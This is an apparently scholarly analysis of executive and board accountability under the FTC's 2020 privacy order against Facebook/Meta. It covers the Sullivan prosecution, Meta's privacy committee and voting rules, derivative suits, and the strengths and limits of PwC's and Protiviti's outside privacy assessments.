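The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, the best-known criminal case against an executive who misled the FTC about data, did not involve a certification. Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating a 2014 breach. According to the San Francisco federal appeals court's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a hacker had found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store software, and used it to download sensitive information on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security, testified about its use of encryption, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

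In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account and found the same kind of key. They downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the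 breach had shown that some of it was not.

Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the fall of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that no data had been downloaded. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a consent agreement it had reached with Uber and prepared another with more reporting duties.

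A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, or concealing a felony, in this case the hackers' crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records that the justices declined to take the case. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

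Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent. The court did not decide whether silence alone would be enough, because Uber admitted that it had a duty to disclose the breach, and the jury must have found that Sullivan willfully caused Uber to violate that duty. McKeown relied on a statute that punishes anyone who willfully causes another to commit a federal offense. The same reasoning could reach a director at Meta who signs a false sub-certification, knowing that the chief executive will rely on it when he certifies to the FTC, even if the director sends nothing to the agency.

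The case is a weaker precedent for ordinary compliance failures because Sullivan knew about the breach, had just testified on the same subject and approved false statements during an active investigation. His staff had written that news of the breach would "play very badly" with the FTC. In the Running Partners example, nobody intends to deceive, so prosecutors would have no comparable evidence.

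Sullivan's conduct also exposes a weakness in any system of sub-certifications. A company under Facebook's order would have good reason to ask someone in his job to sign one. The requirement might frighten such a person into telling the truth, and would give prosecutors better evidence if he lied. But the chief executive would still depend on his word, and Uber's general counsel and new chief executive both received false or incomplete accounts from Sullivan or his department.

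### An order that follows an executive

The FTC can also hold an executive responsible without proving that he lied. In October 2022 it accused Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace owned by Uber, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of security failures that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The FTC alleged that a 2018 incident had alerted the company to its weak security and that Rellas had never hired a senior executive to oversee security. Both accepted a consent order, which the agency finalized in January 2023.

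The order also requires Rellas to set up an information security program at any later business that collects information from more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security. Commissioner Christine Wilson, one of the three who had approved the Facebook settlement, objected to naming him. She argued that a chief executive has many responsibilities and that the FTC should not use a settlement to decide which should come first.

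Wilson's objection has some force for a large company, where the chief executive may have little to do with a particular failure. But holding an executive personally responsible is useful when a company closes. Uber closed Drizly in 2024, so the marketplace's duties now have little effect, while Rellas's can still apply at other companies.

Facebook's order, by contrast, requires Zuckerberg to sign only while he runs the company, and the duty passes to his successor if he leaves. The two dissenting commissioners thought the FTC had not investigated him enough to justify leaving him out as a defendant. Simons and colleagues replied that this put "optics over substance", because he would have to certify compliance every quarter under threat of criminal penalties. That answer depends on prosecutors being able to prove what he knew, whereas an order like the one against Rellas imposes a duty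 to act regardless of his state of mind.

### Compliance officers under European law

EU law requires the largest platforms to have compliance officers, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, sets this requirement in Article 41 for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 28 of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, sets it for "gatekeepers", the companies that control important services between businesses and their customers. Meta is subject to both articles.

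Both articles require the company to set up a compliance function that is independent of its operational work and has enough authority, resources and access to the management body, the company's top decision-makers. An independent senior manager leads the function, reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks of noncompliance. The company cannot remove this manager without the management body's prior approval. Under the Digital Services Act, the function also helps organize the yearly independent audit.

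The European rules give compliance officers more independence and access than the 2020 order does, because they separate the officers from operations and let their head report directly to the management body. They protect officers less against dismissal, because the management body can include the executives whose decisions the officer has questioned, whereas Facebook needs the votes of independent directors to remove an officer. Neither article requires the head of compliance or the chief executive to sign a periodic certification. The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to set up the compliance function.

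There is little evidence on how compliance functions work in practice. Each year, auditors examine the compliance function required by the Digital Services Act, but a finding that it has qualified staff and a proper reporting line does not show that it has changed a product. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, more than a year after both had to have compliance functions in place. Meta's fine concerned its practice of giving users a choice between accepting personalized advertising and paying for a version without ads. Its top management knew about this practice and defended it in public. A compliance officer could have warned against it but had no power to stop it. If such warnings have changed a company's plans, the cases have probably not been made public.

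## Board committees and the limits on a controlling shareholder

A company's directors can normally dismiss its chief executive. This check was weak at Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg was both chief executive and chairman and held most of the votes that elect directors. In Part X of the 2020 order, the FTC tried to create a group of directors whom he could not easily punish for doing their job.

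### The Independent Privacy Committee

The order gave Facebook 120 days to set up an Independent Privacy Committee, either by creating a new committee or by rewriting the charter of an existing one. Its members must be independent directors, which rules out executives, employees and anyone whose ties to the company would interfere with their judgment. They must be able to understand compliance programs and read privacy policies, but they do not have to know how software handles data. They must also have any other experience the job reasonably requires.

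A second group of independent directors, the Independent Nominating Committee, decides who meets these tests. The board cannot nominate a director, or add or remove privacy committee members, without the nominating committee's recommendation.

The privacy committee meets at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers brief it on the state of the privacy program, compliance with the order, and material risks that are new or unresolved. Once a year they also explain what they are doing to reduce those risks. The assessor reports at each quarterly meeting, first with managers present and then alone with the independent directors. After each assessment, which takes place every two years, the private session must cover "any problems or difficulties with management", and managers must then present a plan to fix the weaknesses the assessor found.

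The private sessions matter because the committee otherwise depends on what managers choose to tell it. The order does not require Facebook to send the committee the quarterly privacy report. In the Running Partners example, the forgotten copies of runners' routes would come up only if a manager or the assessor raised them. An assessor who found them could tell the directors without the chief executive present.

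The committee votes on the appointment and removal of compliance officers and assessors, but not on products. It cannot stop a launch, whereas the safety committee at the AI developer OpenAI can delay a model's release.

### The two-thirds vote

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, according to a letter to fellow shareholders from the Illinois state treasurer, Frerichs (2026). Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares. He has more than 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. Attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after its annual meeting on 27 May point to about the same share of votes, with the Class B shares present carrying 3.42 billion of roughly 5.62 billion possible votes, or 60.9%.

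Delaware law, which governed Facebook's charter, normally lets a majority of votes remove a director between elections, so Zuckerberg could do it alone. The order required Facebook to amend its charter so that shareholders need two-thirds of all outstanding votes to remove a privacy committee member solely for good-faith committee work. That is about 3.75 billion votes, some 320 million more than the Class B shares carried in May. Zuckerberg would need about one in seven of the votes held by everyone else, and abstentions would count against him.

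The gap between Zuckerberg's share of the votes and two-thirds can shrink. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, put Zuckerberg's share at nearly 60%, slightly lower than it is now. If Meta bought back about 22% of its Class A shares and Zuckerberg kept all of his, he alone would hold two-thirds of the votes. The buyback would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the risk is distant. The order forbids Meta to change the clause but does not limit buybacks.

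### What the clause leaves open

Suppose Zuckerberg wants to dismiss a compliance officer, and a committee member named Reyes casts the deciding vote to keep her. The two-thirds rule stops him from removing Reyes for that vote. Several other routes remain:

- **Another reason.** The clause covers removal "solely" for committee work. If Reyes has also opposed an acquisition, Zuckerberg could cite that. The clause also requires two-thirds when someone uses another reason to get around it, but Reyes would have to prove that intent.
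- **The next election.** Meta's directors stand for election every year. If the nominating committee does not put Reyes forward again, she leaves when her successor is elected, and nobody has removed her.
- **A different committee.** The board can take Reyes off the privacy committee and leave her on the board if the nominating committee recommends it. The charter clause protects her seat on the board.
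- **More members.** The order sets no maximum size for the committee. If it has three members and Reyes is in a majority of two, two new members could outvote her side.

Three of these routes can go through the nominating committee, whose members have no two-thirds protection. Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect them each year and to remove them between elections. He could also nominate a rival to Reyes, because the order restricts nominations by the board but not by shareholders.

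Chopra also wrote in a footnote that companies rarely remove directors mid-term, so the clause guards against something unlikely to happen. Directors usually leave without a shareholder vote on their departure. In April 2026, for example, Hock Tan and Tracey Travis told the company that they would not stand for re-election, according to Meta (2026).

These routes are still harder than dismissal by one man, because most need the help of independent directors. Those directors would have to explain to the assessor, and perhaps to the FTC, why a member lost her seat soon after an awkward vote. The order makes retaliation slower and easier to notice, but does not prevent it.

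### Whose interests the members serve

Part X provides that nothing in the order changes the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Members of the privacy committee therefore have no separate duty to Facebook's users. Chopra thought this would leave even truly independent directors unable to do much for users' privacy.

His objection is strongest where the order permits a harmful practice. If managers propose a profitable feature that collects more data, and they document the risks and get users' consent, a committee member can object that the feature may damage the company's reputation or lead to fines. She has no duty to object merely because users would be worse off. She does have a duty to object when a practice would violate the order, because Delaware law does not allow directors to knowingly break the law for profit.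 The committee is therefore better suited to enforcing the order than to protecting privacy in ways the order does not require.

### The dissents and the majority's answers

Chopra and his fellow commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter objected to much more than the committee. Chopra wrote that the committee had little independence and that its only clear power was to check that the company had done its paperwork. Simons and colleagues answered that the order would "extinguish" Zuckerberg's ability to make privacy decisions unilaterally, because business units, compliance officers and the committee would share responsibility for them. That overstates the order, which gives none of these groups an express right to block a launch. Simons and colleagues argued more convincingly that no court would have removed Zuckerberg or taken away his votes.

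Both dissenters also complained that the order did not limit what Facebook could collect. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted Slaughter as "skeptical" that it would discipline the company's treatment of data. Chopra compared it to a rule that lets carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. He gave the example of Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The company would have to describe the risks to users but could then go ahead.

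The majority replied that the FTC enforces the law and cannot regulate "by fiat", so limits on data collection were a matter for Congress. Chopra argued that the FTC could instead reopen the 2012 order under its own rules and add limits itself, and that a court hearing an appeal would give its decision substantial deference. Simons and colleagues compared the settlement with what a judge might award and did not discuss this option. It also carried legal risk, since Meta went to court when the FTC tried to use the same procedure in 2023.

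The FTC majority compared the $5 billion penalty with Facebook's profit and with earlier penalties. Chopra wanted to compare it with what Facebook had gained by breaking the order, as the FTC had done in 2012, when Google paid $22.5 million over a violation that had earned it an estimated $4 million at most. He thought Facebook's gains were probably well above $5 billion, but gave no calculation. Slaughter noted that the company's annual revenue had grown from $5 billion to over $55 billion during the years of alleged violations. Much of that growth would have happened anyway, so it does not show how much Facebook gained from the violations. The majority published no estimate of the gains.

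The commissioners disagreed most sharply over Zuckerberg himself. Chopra wrote that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files and that the majority could not cite any sworn testimony from him to justify releasing him from liability. Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review. Simons and colleagues replied that the FTC's staff had reviewed millions of pages, and that keeping the right to sue Zuckerberg over violations "we did not find" would not serve the public. This does not answer Chopra's complaint that the staff had not looked hard enough where they might have found violations.

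The majority also cited settlements in which the government had released officers of Barclays and Wells Fargo from liability. Those releases were narrower than Facebook's because they covered only the conduct in the complaints and related business. Chopra suggested that the settlement could at least have required Facebook to attest that it knew of no other violations. This would not have burdened an honest company, and the majority did not explain why the settlement lacked it.

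The outside law firm Kelley Drye considered the release unexceptional but called the charter clause "a remarkable example of government intervention in a public company's operations".

### Who has served and what they have done

Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner, chaired the privacy committee in its early years, and Robert Kimmitt, the board's lead independent director, was also a member. Meta no longer has a committee for privacy alone. According to its April proxy statement (Meta, 2026), it reorganized its board committees in 2025 and created an audit and privacy committee that oversees accounting, financial reporting, the privacy program, and product and regulatory compliance.

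In 2019 Simons and colleagues promised a committee "focused solely on privacy-related risks and Order compliance". The order does not use the word "solely" in this context and lets Facebook use an existing committee, so merging the privacy and audit committees appears to be allowed if every member meets the tests for independence and experience. Directors on an audit committee are used to questioning outside auditors, which may help them question an assessor. But they must now divide their time between privacy and the accounts of one of the world's largest companies.

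The public knows very little about how the committee has used its powers, because Part X does not require Facebook to publish minutes, briefings or votes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directors have ever refused to remove an officer, rejected an assessor or persuaded managers to change a product.

At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, proposed that the company report each year on how it obtains and uses data for AI. The board opposed the proposal and cited oversight by the audit and privacy committee among its reasons, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). According to the same page, 11 of the 12 director nominees that year were independent.

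Outsiders learn little even from a vote against management, because Meta's reported totals combine Zuckerberg's votes with everyone else's. Frerichs supported a proposal that Meta report results separately for each class of shares, which would at least show how ordinary shareholders voted on the directors who oversee the order.

### The Delaware suit over the 2012 order

Shareholders could also challenge the board under the duties that Part X leaves unchanged. After the Cambridge Analytica reports in 2018, several pension funds and other investors filed a derivative suit in Delaware against Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and other current and former directors and officers. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

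The shareholders mainly claimed that the directors had breached their duty of oversight. Delaware courts trace this duty to a 1996 decision about the health company Caremark. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports legal risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Poor judgment or carelessness is not enough, and most such claims fail before trial. The 2012 order helped the shareholders because it had given the board written notice of the risks the company had to control. In 2023, a judge refused to dismiss the suit.

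The trial began on 16 July 2025 before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, without a jury. The shareholders wanted the defendants to repay the company more than $8 billion for the FTC penalty and other costs. They also alleged that Facebook had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, which the defendants denied. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified.

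The $190 million settlement was less than 4% of the FTC penalty. According to the shareholder proposal on PRI's site, it was the second-largest ever in a derivative case about oversight. The judge never ruled on whether the directors had ignored the 2012 order. In 2019 the Los Angeles Times had argued that forcing Zuckerberg and Sandberg to testify would be worthwhile even if a trial brought in less money than a settlement. The Delaware case nearly forced them to testify, but it settled first.

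A similar suit would go differently under Part X. The directors could easily show that they had a reporting system, since the order requires one. They would find it harder to claim ignorance of a problem that managers or the assessor had raised at a quarterly meeting, and the company's records of that meeting would be evidence. Committee members therefore have a personal reason to follow up on warnings, even though the order imposes no penalty on a director who ignores them. Managers also have an incentive to keep alarming details out of the briefings, which is another reason the assessor's private session is important.

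### Alphabet's settlement

Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to a different kind of settlement two months earlier. Two Michigan pension funds had accused its leaders, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, of exposing the company to antitrust liability in search, advertising technology and app distribution. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The agreement, filed in San Francisco federal court on 30 May 2025, would require Alphabet to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

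Alphabet's audit and compliance committee had been responsible for these risks. The company promised a separate board committee for risk and compliance, a committee of senior vice presidents reporting to Pichai, and a group of product managers and compliance specialists. Press reports said these changes had to last at least four years, compared with 20 for the FTC's order against Facebook.

Alphabet's $500 million is larger than Meta's $190 million, but the two are hard to compare because Meta was to receive its money, whereas Alphabet promised to spend its own on work, some of which it might have done anyway. Over ten years, Alphabet's commitment averages $50 million a year, or about 0.014% of its 2024 revenue.

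Alphabet also has controlling shareholders, since Page and Brin together hold just over half the votes, and the reported terms did not change their voting power. No regulator is a party to the agreement. If the new committee does its job badly, shareholders are the most likely to challenge it, but they would first have to learn about the problem.

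## Outside assessors: who hires them, what they test and what they missed

The privacy committee meets privately with the assessor, and what it learns depends on what the assessor tests and whose claims the assessor accepts. Facebook already had an outside assessor under the 2012 order, the accounting firm PwC, whose published opinions gave no sign of the failures that led to the $5 billion penalty.

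### PwC's three favorable reports

The 2012 order required an assessment of the first 180 days of Facebook's privacy program and another every two years. PwC (2013) covered the 180 days to 11 February 2013, PwC (2015) the next two years, and PwC (2017) the two years after that.

For each assessment, Facebook's managers wrote a list of assertions, which are general statements about the program. Under each one they listed controls, the policies and procedures that were supposed to make it true. PwC then tested the controls. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions and 61 controls. The part of PwC's report that described the controls and tests was about 56 pages long in 2013, 36 in 2015 and 30 in 2017.

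According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), PwC concluded in all three of its assessments that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) printed the rest of the 2017 opinion, which was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", so PwC was vouching for the program as Facebook had described it.

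The Cambridge Analytica leak spanned the periods of two PwC reports, though The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) placed it in the period of the 2017 report. Aleksandr Kogan's app began collecting data in 2014, during the second period, and Facebook learned from a newspaper in December 2015, during the third, that he had passed the data on. The privacy group EPIC (2018), which obtained redacted copies of the assessments, contrasted PwC's 2017 conclusion with Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from 87 million users. Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) noted that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leak. PwC's favorable opinion is harder to defend if Facebook had, since PwC's method otherwise gave it little reason to look for the leak.

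PwC did catch one weakness. Facebook required makers of phones and other devices to go through a certification process before it gave them special access to users' profiles. In 2013 PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked what the manufacturers told it, and warned that poor monitoring made it harder to detect privacy settings that did not work. Facebook then changed the control so that manufacturers agreed to its data use policy instead of validating their compliance. Facebook later told Senator Ron Wyden that PwC had tested the new control in the next two assessments and found no exceptions.

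Facebook was allowed to replace the control because a company under assessment chooses its own controls. PwC had found that Facebook was not checking the manufacturers' behavior, but the new control tested only whether they had agreed to a document. In June 2018, five years after the FTC received PwC's warning, the *New York Times* reported that some manufacturers could retrieve data even from users' friends who believed they had barred such sharing. Facebook argued that the 2012 order permitted this because the manufacturers were its service providers.

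The FTC did question the reports' scope, asking in June 2015 for PwC to verify in detail how far the assessment covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it. PwC explained that affiliates operating independently were outside the assessment, although it tested Facebook's controls wherever those companies used them. The names of the companies discussed, which may include WhatsApp, bought by Facebook in 2014, are hidden in the public copies of these letters. The FTC asked a similar question about the 2017 report and got a similar answer.

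### Attesting to a program and auditing conduct

PwC's reports are attestations, in which an accountant gives an opinion on statements made by the client's management. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an ordinary auditor measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, while an assessor doing an attestation certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself.

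The most detailed critique is Gray (2018), *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. Megan Gray had worked at the FTC and by then worked for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. She examined PwC's redacted reports on Google and Facebook. The Google assessment covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, had particular employees working on it, and adjusted it when its business changed. To confirm such points, the assessor could note that Google had published a privacy policy, trained some employees, and given managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

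Gray borrows two illustrations from security specialists. In the first, a company designs its own high-jump bar, records its height, and jumps over it, while the certifier confirms only that the jump took place. In the second, an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak one.

In the Running Partners example, Facebook's managers would assert that the company deletes precise location records after 30 days. An accountant attesting to this could read the policy, interview the engineer responsible, inspect the deletion schedule and find nothing wrong. An auditor of conduct would search Facebook's systems for routes older than 30 days, and might find the copies in the other team's database.

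The accountants' vocabulary hides this difference from a lay reader. PwC wrote that it had "independently tested" each of Google's controls through inquiry, observation, inspection and examination. Gray points out that an "inquiry" test can consist of asking employees whether the management assertion is true.

She also lists what she could not find in the redacted reports:

- a map of where personal data flowed inside the company and out of it
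- any check on whether users understood and agreed to what the company did with their data
- an inventory of privacy promises made outside the official policy
- any discussion of known violations

The first Google assessment covered the months in which Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, the violation behind its 2012 penalty, but the public version does not mention it. The missing data map may have mattered most at Facebook, where advertising engineers wrote in 2021 that they could not control where data went. An assessor who had asked for a map in 2013 might have brought the problem to the FTC's attention eight years earlier. However, Gray could not rule out that the redacted text included a map.

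Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had reached similar conclusions in a 2016 article on the assessments of Google and the camera maker TRENDnet. In the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argues that policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, and that this confusion benefits the FTC and the companies because both can present the reports as an effective tool. He adds that accounting and security firms have a lucrative and growing business in producing them.

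PwC has a reasonable defense, because the 2012 order asked for "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", which include attestation. Gray accepts that an attestation with enough detail would look much like an audit. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the FTC, which wrote an undemanding order and could have demanded better reports. In 2012 David Vladeck, then the FTC's consumer protection director, promised that auditors would make sure the companies met their commitments. Seven years later he told MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

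A weak assessment can also help the company. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in the FTC's case against the identity-protection firm LifeLock, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security when an outside assessor had approved it. The other commissioners disagreed, but a court might accept her argument. Gray recommends that the FTC state plainly that an assessment does not protect a company.

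### What the 2020 order changed

Part VIII of the 2020 order answers several of these criticisms:

- The FTC must approve both Facebook's choice of assessor and any decision by the privacy committee to dismiss it.
- The assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert.
- The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the program, and name the evidence behind its findings.
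- The assessor may not refuse to give the FTC documents by claiming that they are confidential.
- Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor.

The last rule would settle the question PwC's 2017 report left open. If Facebook now misled its assessor about a leak, it would violate the order even if it had told the FTC nothing false. The rule on evidence makes it harder to present an interview as a test, because the FTC can see what the assessor examined and ask for the papers. Parts VII and VIII also name WhatsApp, so Facebook cannot exclude it as an independent affiliate.

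As under the older model, Facebook chooses the candidate and pays the bill, and the assessor uses standards "generally accepted in the profession". Managers' statements can still support a finding, because the assessor is barred only from relying "primarily" on them. Facebook also designs most of the safeguards that the assessor tests.

An assessor under Part VIII would have a better chance of finding the old routes from Running Partners, but would first have to know that the second database existed. If Facebook's engineers do not know where the copies are, the assessor will probably sample the systems the engineers know about.

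### Protiviti's first assessment

Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm owned by the staffing company Robert Half, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021, the first six months in which the program had to be running. Facebook sent it to the FTC on 1 July 2021. The report was more than 230 pages long, roughly four times the length of PwC's 2017 report, which had covered two years.

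Protiviti reported that its review was independent. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) says that Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. Using an outside framework partly addresses Gray's complaint that the company sets its own standard.

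Protiviti called the program's scope and structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and said the "key foundational elements" of an effective program were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary". It also concluded that the program's gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work" and more investment.

Facebook's cover letter (Facebook, 2021) says Protiviti made three general observations about what Facebook needed to do: strengthen the central privacy organization so that it worked as an independent compliance function, get the whole company thinking in terms of risks and controls, with rigorous documentation, and use more technology. On the first, Protiviti remarked that product teams carry out the daily controls themselves in nearly all effective privacy programs. Swift reports that Protiviti also wanted some of the work "prioritized and accelerated",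 apparently in automation. Meta's later move to software-led reviews therefore follows the general direction of Protiviti's advice, although the public text does not show whether Protiviti meant that software should take over the reviews.

According to the letter, Protiviti also met the board's privacy committee four times in six months and spoke with its chair between meetings, and Facebook fixed some problems as they came up. Unlike PwC, Protiviti had a duty to report to the directors, which is a clear improvement in who hears about a weakness and how soon.

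### Do gaps mean the program failed?

In May 2023 the FTC cited Protiviti's report as evidence that Meta had violated the 2020 order. The agency's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* stated that the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps presented "substantial risks to the public". The FTC found reason to believe that Meta had failed to establish and implement an effective privacy program.

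The FTC described deficiencies in ten areas, including risk assessment, privacy review, incident management, data deletion and employee training. It considered the problems with outside developers especially significant because they involved the same areas that had led to its earlier case.

Meta reads the report differently. When the report became public in 2021, Protti said that it "does exactly what the Order mandates" by giving an objective view and identifying gaps that the company could improve. Part VIII requires the assessor to look for gaps, and a competent assessor will find some in any program, so a list of gaps does not show that the program is ineffective. In its formal reply, Meta (2024) claimed to have "more than satisfied" every requirement of Part VII.

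Meta is right that gaps alone prove little. If the FTC treated every weakness as a violation, companies would have reason to choose assessors who, like PwC, mostly find nothing. But Part VIII also requires the assessor to judge whether the program is effective. PwC had concluded three times that it was, while Protiviti wrote in the public text only that the elements needed for an effective program were in place.

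The wording of Part VII also favors the FTC. The 2012 order required only a "reasonably designed" program, while the 2020 order requires one that "protects" users' information. Protiviti assessed the program over the six months after the deadline for setting it up and found that substantial work remained. Meta could answer that no company finishes such a program in 180 days and that the law rarely requires perfection. A court would then have to decide how serious the gaps were, which outsiders cannot judge.

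The FTC's position is weaker because the findings were two years old by May 2023, and Facebook had told the agency in 2021 that it was already addressing them. The order to show cause also draws on the FTC staff's own investigation, but *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a law firm's note, concluded that many of the allegations evidently came from Protiviti's first report.

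Newer assessments would help settle the dispute. The order's schedule calls for one covering the two years to April 2023 and another for the two years to April 2025. Neither appears to have been published, even in redacted form, so the public evidence on the program's quality still comes mainly from its first six months.

### What redaction hides

The FTC released Protiviti's report only after the news service MLex requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It released the first 15 pages, then the rest in December 2021. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, found that the FTC had blacked out even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and the number of people it interviewed. Protiviti wrote that it had tested whether outside apps could operate only within the limits set by Facebook's technical documentation and terms. The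 FTC withheld the description of how Protiviti did this test, which is the one most relevant to Cambridge Analytica.

The redactions also prevent a comparison with PwC. Facebook's cover letter gave figures for the effort that went into Protiviti's assessment and described PwC's work for 2015 to 2017 in a footnote, but both are missing from the public copy. The letter reports an increase in the number of safeguards since PwC's last count in 2019, but the size of the increase is also redacted.

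The FTC's allegations are also heavily redacted. Its preliminary findings contain more than a thousand numbered paragraphs on the weaknesses in the program, most of them blacked out, and about a hundred readable ones on the expired-apps and Messenger Kids errors. The redactions help explain why press coverage concentrated on the two errors, and they have also led critics to claim more than they could know. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, advocacy groups wrote that the assessor, Protiviti, had described "widespread violations", while admitting that they did not know the full extent. In the readable passages, Protiviti described gaps and weaknesses, and the FTC concluded that they were violations.

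Meta defended the redactions as standard practice for protecting confidential commercial information, and said the FTC had decided on them with input from the company and the assessor. Swift attributes the extent of the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. He says the FTC has to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless the agency can show that the company does not treat the information that way.

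Some secrecy is justified because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help data thieves, but disclosing the number of interviews would not. Gray argues that publishing more would also improve the assessments, since an assessment firm that relied too heavily on its client's word would risk its reputation. She notes that accounting rules do not stop the FTC from publishing the reports, and that Congress can obtain them without redactions.

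### The company pays the assessor

Protiviti addressed its report to Protti, who ran the program under assessment, with a copy to the privacy committee. PwC had also treated Facebook as its client. Such a firm wants to be hired for the next assessment and perhaps for other work, and the person it criticizes may influence whether it is hired.

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the assessor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment there with the state regulator. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent teams sent by the researchers measured the same emissions and found that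 59% did.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a privacy program, so a false report is easier to detect in Gujarat than at Facebook.

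Research on company accounts is less consistent. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of managed profits at companies that paid their auditors more for other services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Auditors may resist pressure from clients when a faulty opinion could ruin their reputation or bring lawsuits. An FTC assessor faces less of that risk, because few people can read its report.

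Part VIII includes few of the measures that changed behavior in Gujarat. The FTC can reject Facebook's candidate, but it does not assign the assessor or set its pay. FTC staff can obtain the assessor's documents and, if they have time, use them to do something like a repeat measurement. Protiviti's report shows that a firm chosen and paid by Facebook could still be critical, at least when the FTC and the Justice Department had just approved the firm and were waiting for its findings. Later assessors may be more cautious because they have seen the FTC use the first report against the client that paid for it. The changes proposed in 2023 would make the assessor's judgment matter more, because Meta could not launch anything new until its assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps.

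Gray proposed in 2018 that the FTC hire and direct the assessors and the companies pay for them. One obstacle is the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which restricts agencies' use of money that Congress has not appropriated. In 2004 the government's audit office decided that the Small Business Administration had broken this law by making lenders pay for reviews that the agency was legally required to carry out. Gray argues that the FTC's position is different because no statute requires it to conduct assessments.

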